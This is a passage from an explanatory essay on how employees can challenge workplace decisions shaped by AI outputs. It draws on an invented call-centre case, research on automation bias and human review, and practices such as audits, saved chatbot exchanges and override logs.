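Another approach is to give employees these rights in every dismissal, whether or not anyone used AI. Orion Newby won against Adelphi University because it had denied him a fair procedure, and he did not have to prove how its detector worked. An employee with a general right to reasons, a hearing and an appeal wouldn't need to find out what the manager had typed into an AI. This would cost employers more because they would have to hold hearings even for dismissals that involved no software. It would also be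 a big change in California, where employers can generally dismiss someone on a hunch and without giving a reason, although, as things stand, they will need corroboration to dismiss someone mainly on a computer's recommendation.

Under the GDPR, European employees can ask an employer for the personal data it holds about them, whether or not a decision was solely automated. A prompt that names an employee probably contains some of that data. The company may withhold parts to protect other people, and the executive may have used a private account or deleted the chat. But the request is free, and it could reveal the wording of the question as well as the AI's answer.

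None of these laws would help the accountant with the original complaint about how to keep the books, because an instruction to record a payment in a certain way isn't a decision to discipline, dismiss or rate anyone. Whether the accountant can challenge the instruction depends on the company's own rules for using AI.

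## Deployment practices that keep decisions open to challenge

An employer can let staff challenge AI outputs without waiting for a law to require it. It can set rules for who must save a chatbot exchange, who may read it, and what a manager must check before acting on a score. These rules can also cover disputes that the statutes leave out, such as the accountant's disagreement with the chief executive about the books.

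### A warning for hanging up on customers

In an invented case, Marta answers calls for an energy company whose software counts the calls each employee ends within 20 seconds. In October it counts 31 for Marta and labels them "probable call avoidance". Her manager, Tom, types into a chatbot, "Marta has been hanging up on customers. Is this serious enough for a final written warning?" The chatbot replies yes and drafts the letter. An HR officer with 60 letters to review that afternoon approves it.

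At the hearing, Tom says that the system detected call avoidance and that an AI assistant confirmed how serious it was. Marta says her line kept cutting out. Tom replies that, according to the system, the calls ended on her side. She appeals to a senior manager, who reads the same printout and upholds the warning. A faulty socket at Marta's desk caused 26 of the 31 short calls, and she had reported it to the IT helpdesk on 6 October. Nobody checked the helpdesk's records or listened to a call.

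Three people reviewed the flag, so the company can truthfully say that humans made the decision. The chatbot's apparent second opinion was based only on what Tom had typed, and Tom had assumed that the software was right.

### How well reviewers correct AI errors

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates to interview. For each job, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good résumés, and one was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias. Without an AI, participants choosing for well-paid jobs favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias,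 modelled on real language models, participants' choices were about as biased as its recommendations. Some participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted their choices towards them.

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. But the paper describes the drop as a trend, and none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on such a test.

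The participants were not recruiters choosing real colleagues, and four minutes is not long. But more time might not have helped much, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and no single choice among them was a mistake. A careful reviewer could approve every shortlist without finding anything to correct, even though the shortlists together were discriminatory.

Professionals have also failed to correct a biased AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the biased AI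 could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one.

These professionals followed the AI's advice in only about 55% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance, so they were not simply deferring to it. Some overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. Participants may also have had a financial reason to follow the biased AI, since its predictions were somewhat more accurate and they earned more when their chosen applicants performed well. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

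Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of planted errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Marta's reviewers faced the harder kind. The software had counted her short calls correctly, and the mistake was in interpreting the count.

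People can improve on an AI when they do more of the work themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. A recruiter who searches a database of CVs learns much more about the candidates than a manager who approves a finished list.

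Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The policies concern governments, but the same standard of evidence could reasonably apply to companies that rely on human review.

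An employer has to test its own reviewers, because published experiments can't supply that evidence for a particular company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

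### Forty wrong flags and three reversals

An employer can test for rubber-stamping by giving a random sample of reviewed flags to auditors who don't know what the reviewers decided. The auditors investigate each case from the beginning and hear from the employee. If reviewers examined 400 flags and the auditors find that 10% of the sample were wrong, the reviewers should have reversed about 40. If they reversed only three, the review is not working.

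The number of reversals is not enough by itself, because the reviewers also have to reverse the right flags.

| What the reviewers did | Wrong flags reversed (of 40) | Correct flags reversed (of 360) | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved everything | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Reversed three wrong flags | 3 | 0 | 37 |
| Reversed 40 flags at random | 4 | 36 | 72 |
| Reversed 40 flags, mostly the wrong ones | 36 | 4 | 8 |

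If an employer gives reviewers a target of 40 reversals, they may well reverse decisions at random to meet it, which is worse than no review. The employer should compare the reviewers' decisions with the auditors' case by case, without telling reviewers how many reversals it expects.

The audited error rate is also uncertain. If the auditors find ten wrong flags in a sample of 100, the true number among all 400 could plausibly be from about 20 to 70. Three reversals are far too few even if the number is 20. But if only 1% of the flags were wrong, there would be four errors, and reversing three of them would be excellent. A low reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has measured how often the system is wrong.

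*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the use of an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, covering 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans in an American health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or stopped checking so carefully.

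Suppose one patient in five has a clot and the AI catches 88% of them, the average for such systems in earlier research. If it also clears 97% of patients without a clot, 12% of its positive findings are false, and the radiologists who reject 12% could be rejecting exactly the false ones. If it clears only 86%, also an average from earlier research, 39% of its positive findings are false, and the radiologists are accepting most of its mistakes.

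Some of these radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. An employer can cheaply check for similar differences among its own reviewers. If two reviewers get similar cases and one reverses half of the AI's decisions while the other reverses none, at least one is making a lot of mistakes.

Auditors also need better evidence than the reviewers had. If they check Marta's flag against the same call log, they will find 31 short calls and mark the flag as correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases that are known to be wrong. An employer could also add a few such cases to the ordinary queue to see who notices, as long as it intercepts them before they affect a real employee.

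### Keeping the exchange and showing it

If Marta had seen Tom's question to the chatbot, she could have pointed out that it took her guilt for granted. A company can make such a challenge possible by requiring managers to save the whole exchange, any files they uploaded, the date, and the model's name and version. The manager then gives the employee this record before the hearing, with other people's personal details removed. The version matters because a newer model may answer the same prompt differently.

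The lawsuits against Krafton and Autofit show how useful saved prompts can be and how quickly they disappear. Records go missing even in research on oversight. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of one AI model in 17 configurations, kept the labels and scores for only eight. It recommends also recording who has to justify an AI assessment, who may scrutinise it and what triggers action.

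Even when a workplace saves managers' exchanges with an AI, a manager can decide first and then stage a neutral exchange. The saved exchanges also don't help employees who receive 40 pages of them only an hour before the hearing. When the AI produces a score, the useful record is instead the data behind it, the threshold and any label the software added.

### Judging first

A manager who writes down a judgement before seeing the AI output leaves evidence of whether the output changed that judgement. The system can withhold the output until the manager has saved a short, dated assessment. If Tom writes "no concerns about Marta's calls" and asks for a final warning an hour later, he has to explain what changed his mind.

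The evidence is mixed on whether making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation improves decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), measures such as delaying the recommendation reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but they mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians saw an AI's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher, and those who judged first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between these two groups could easily be chance.

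*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a smaller study, found that five specialists who diagnosed first ended up agreeing closely with the AI, while six physicians who used it throughout stayed more independent. With so few physicians, individual habits could explain the difference. People who have committed to an answer may also feel free to take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

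Judging first is therefore useful more for the record it leaves than for any gain in accuracy. Marta can use Tom's first assessment at her appeal even if writing it did not improve his judgement.

The AI shouldn't see that assessment. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of AI models on 61 difficult medical cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. The models named at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 66% of runs without the list and 94% with it, although they had instructions to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5 percentage points on average and 30 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected, so newer models may be less susceptible. But keeping the human's view out of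 the prompt takes no extra work, and it makes agreement between the human and the AI better evidence that they are right.

Managers can defeat this practice by writing something vague about everyone, such as "some concerns". The form should require a specific judgement and the evidence for it.

### Reasons that stand without the AI

A company can require every decision against an employee to rest on reasons that would still hold if the AI had never run. Under this rule, "The system detected call avoidance" would not be an acceptable reason, but "I listened to ten of the calls, and in eight of them Marta hung up while the customer was speaking" would be. Marta can challenge the manager's account of the calls, even if the AI flagged them first.

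A lawsuit against Meta shows why a company might want such reasons on file. The Institute for Employment Studies' *AI and inclusion* (2026) describes claims that Meta drew up a list of employees to lay off from AI performance ratings, monitoring of their activity and scores for their use of AI. The employees say that people on parental or disability-related leave were disproportionately laid off, and that managers who knew the work did not choose whom to lay off. Meta disputes this and says people made the decisions. A separate reason for each person, written by managers at the time, would be good evidence for Meta, while the lack of such notes would make the employees' account easier to believe.

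This practice is weak because people can find reasons for almost anything. In the hiring experiment, a participant could have defended any of the four equally qualified candidates with true statements from the candidate's résumé. A manager can also ask a chatbot to write the independent reasons. It is harder for managers to invent reasons to fit the output if they record them before seeing it.

An output can be useful even when the person acting on it has no independent reason to do so. When the Copenhagen dispatch system flags a possible cardiac arrest, the dispatcher should act at once, even without hearing anything unusual. Requiring an independent reason suits dismissals and warnings, where there is time to investigate, much better than emergencies.

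### Equal justification

When only the person who rejects an output has to explain, some people will accept it to save effort. In a similar test by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, with no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no effect either.

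So unequal effort changes what reviewers do, but making the effort equal may not make them more accurate. The experiment also had no group that had to justify accepting a figure. Green treats written reasons for overrides as an untested idea. The better argument for requiring equal justification is that employees can challenge a reason for following an output only if somebody has written it down.

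The company can have managers record what they checked and what they found on the same form, whether they follow the flag or dismiss it. If managers have to complete hundreds of forms, they will soon paste in the same sentence each time. For small matters, such as which of two colleagues takes the early break, the company can make the burden equal by asking for no reasons.

Equal justification can also protect people from bad overrides. Walter (2023) summarises research in which judges often overruled an algorithm's recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. If the judges had followed the algorithm, they would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe. A defendant in such a court would want the judge to explain an override.

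### Logging overrides without penalty

Because the warehouse managers in Poland corrected Amazon's forecasts secretly, headquarters could not learn from the corrections. An override log makes such corrections visible. It should record the output, the decision, the reason and, later, the outcome. A ban on retaliation helps, but targets can also discourage overrides, as with the length-of-stay targets reported at UnitedHealth. A quota of cases per hour has a similar effect, because investigating and overriding an output usually takes longer than accepting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding should not harm an employee's career under such a metric. To help ensure this, the employer could leave contested cases out of the count.

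The outcomes of overrides are as important as the reasons for them, because without outcomes a log can't show whether a reviewer is preventing errors or introducing them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A reviewer who learns that 15 of her last 20 overrides were wrong can become more careful without anyone disciplining her. If her manager uses the same figures in her annual appraisal, she will probably stop making overrides or stop recording them.

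### Shared access and audits by worker representatives

A company may have a paid AI system with access to its policies and records, while the employee has a free chatbot and whatever documents they kept. Letting the employee use the company's system for the dispute narrows this gap. Marta could ask it to list her short calls by date, or ask Tom's question again in neutral words. If the answer changes, she has a good reason to doubt the first one.

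Shared access doesn't make the two sides equal. The employee may be worse at writing prompts, and the system may hold colleagues' private data that the employee shouldn't see. If the system's answers tend to favor whoever is asking, Tom and Marta will each leave with support for their own side. They can still use it to find records, which someone can check.

Other problems show up only across many cases, like the shift pattern that a crew member described to Lee and colleagues. Worker representatives are well placed to look for them because they hear from many employees and depend less on any one manager. They would need regular figures on outputs, overrides and appeals, broken down by shift, site and group, and permission to check a random sample of cases.

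An audit of AI screening has to include people whom no human reviewer saw. *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) points out that a manager who approves a shortlist sees only the names on it, so nobody reviewing the list can notice that a candidate was wrongly rejected. Strydom, who advises employers, therefore recommends logging everything and auditing a sample weighted towards rejections. The AI also shouldn't decide which cases go to a human, because it may be most confident about the cases it has misunderstood.

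Unions and works councils can secure such access by agreement. In 2021, the delivery company Just Eat agreed with two Spanish unions to give workers' representatives information about the algorithms it uses to manage work. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say before an employer introduces technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. California's SB 947 gives unions something to bargain with, because a union contract can exempt an employer from it. But representatives who get only averages chosen by the employer may find nothing, and those without statistical training may mistake chance for a pattern. A successful audit also won't help someone who has already lost their job unless the company agrees to reopen old cases.

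### Keeping some outputs out of some decisions

The best rule for some outputs is not to use them. A university could bar AI detector scores as proof of misconduct, and a company could bar chatbots from recommending dismissals. An employer should consider a ban when the affected person has no way to check the output, when nobody has tested the system on this kind of case, or when the output includes a conclusion about motive that the data doesn't show. "Probable call avoidance" is an example of the last problem, since a call log can't show why a call ended.

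Telling managers to ignore such an output is a weak safeguard. In the hiring experiment, some people who said that the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them still chose very differently after seeing them. Removing the label from the manager's screen and leaving the list of calls is better. But if a barred output is accurate, managers will miss real misconduct or find it more slowly, and they may rely on prejudice instead. Before barring an output, an employer should have evidence that it is worse than what will replace it.

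### The same 31 calls under different rules

Suppose Marta works for a company that has adopted these practices. At the end of October, Tom has to write a short assessment of each team member before the software's figures appear. He writes that Marta is polite and accurate and has complained about her line. He then sees an unlabeled list of 31 calls that ended within 20 seconds. He asks the company's chatbot about company policy on calls that end early, and the system saves the exchange.

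Tom has to record on the form what he checked and what he found. He listens to ten of the calls, and in eight of them the sound cuts out mid-sentence. He sends Marta the list and the chatbot exchange and asks what happened. She sorts the calls by date in the same system and finds that 26 fall between her report to the helpdesk and the repair of the socket. Tom dismisses the flag and writes two sentences in the override log. The whole process takes him about an hour and a half.

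Three months later, the union's representatives look at all the flags for short calls since the summer. Nine of the 14 concern people who sat in the same row of desks, a pattern nobody could have found from Marta's case alone. The company repairs the wiring there and withdraws two warnings that other managers had given.

If Marta had really been hanging up, Tom would have heard her do it, the dates would not have matched any fault, and he could have given her a warning that described particular calls. She could still have appealed, but the company would have had much better evidence than a printout.

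### Time, accuracy and private chatbots

At an hour and a half per flag, reviewing 400 flags a month would take 600 hours, or nearly four full-time employees. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once the volume of AI output persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green making a similar point about reviewers with tight schedules and many cases.

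An employer can reserve the full procedure for decisions that threaten someone's pay or job, rather than telling reviewers to hurry. If 20 of the 400 flags might lead to discipline, investigating them takes 30 hours. The employer can use the other 380 for something harmless, such as deciding where to check the wiring, or raise the threshold so that the software produces fewer of them. Saving prompts and logging overrides add little work once automated. An employer that can't investigate even the serious flags shouldn't discipline people based on them.

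The objection that human review can make decisions less accurate is harder to answer. *RareLens* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone, and tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that, in the trial of clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own, clinicians and AI together did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Suppose a system is right about 95 of 100 employees, and reviewers reverse ten of its outputs, but only three of the reversals are correct. The reviewers remove three errors and add seven, so nine decisions are wrong instead of five.

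Where an audit shows this, the employer should restrict reviewers' discretion, for example by letting them override only when they have a fact the system lacked. This limit would not have hurt Marta, who had a helpdesk report. The other practices are showing employees the prompt, giving them access to the system and auditing its patterns. The objection is much weaker against these because they don't require anyone to override a correct output. They bring in information the AI did not have and help the employer find out whether the system is right 95 times in 100.

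Managers can also avoid all of these rules by asking a chatbot on their own phone. No company can reliably detect this, and a strict ban may encourage people to hide it. A company can encourage honesty by providing a good chatbot that saves exchanges automatically, and by asking on every disciplinary form whether the manager used AI, since lying on the form is riskier than not mentioning it. The requirements to give independent reasons and hear the employee apply whether or not the manager admits to using a chatbot.

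When the chief executive is the one using a private chatbot, only the board or the owners can enforce the rule. They could require any accounting instruction based on an AI answer to include the full exchange, and allow the accountant to attach a written disagreement for the auditor to read. The executive could still insist on the entry, but the accountant could note beside it that ChatGPT was not given the company's policy on small purchases.
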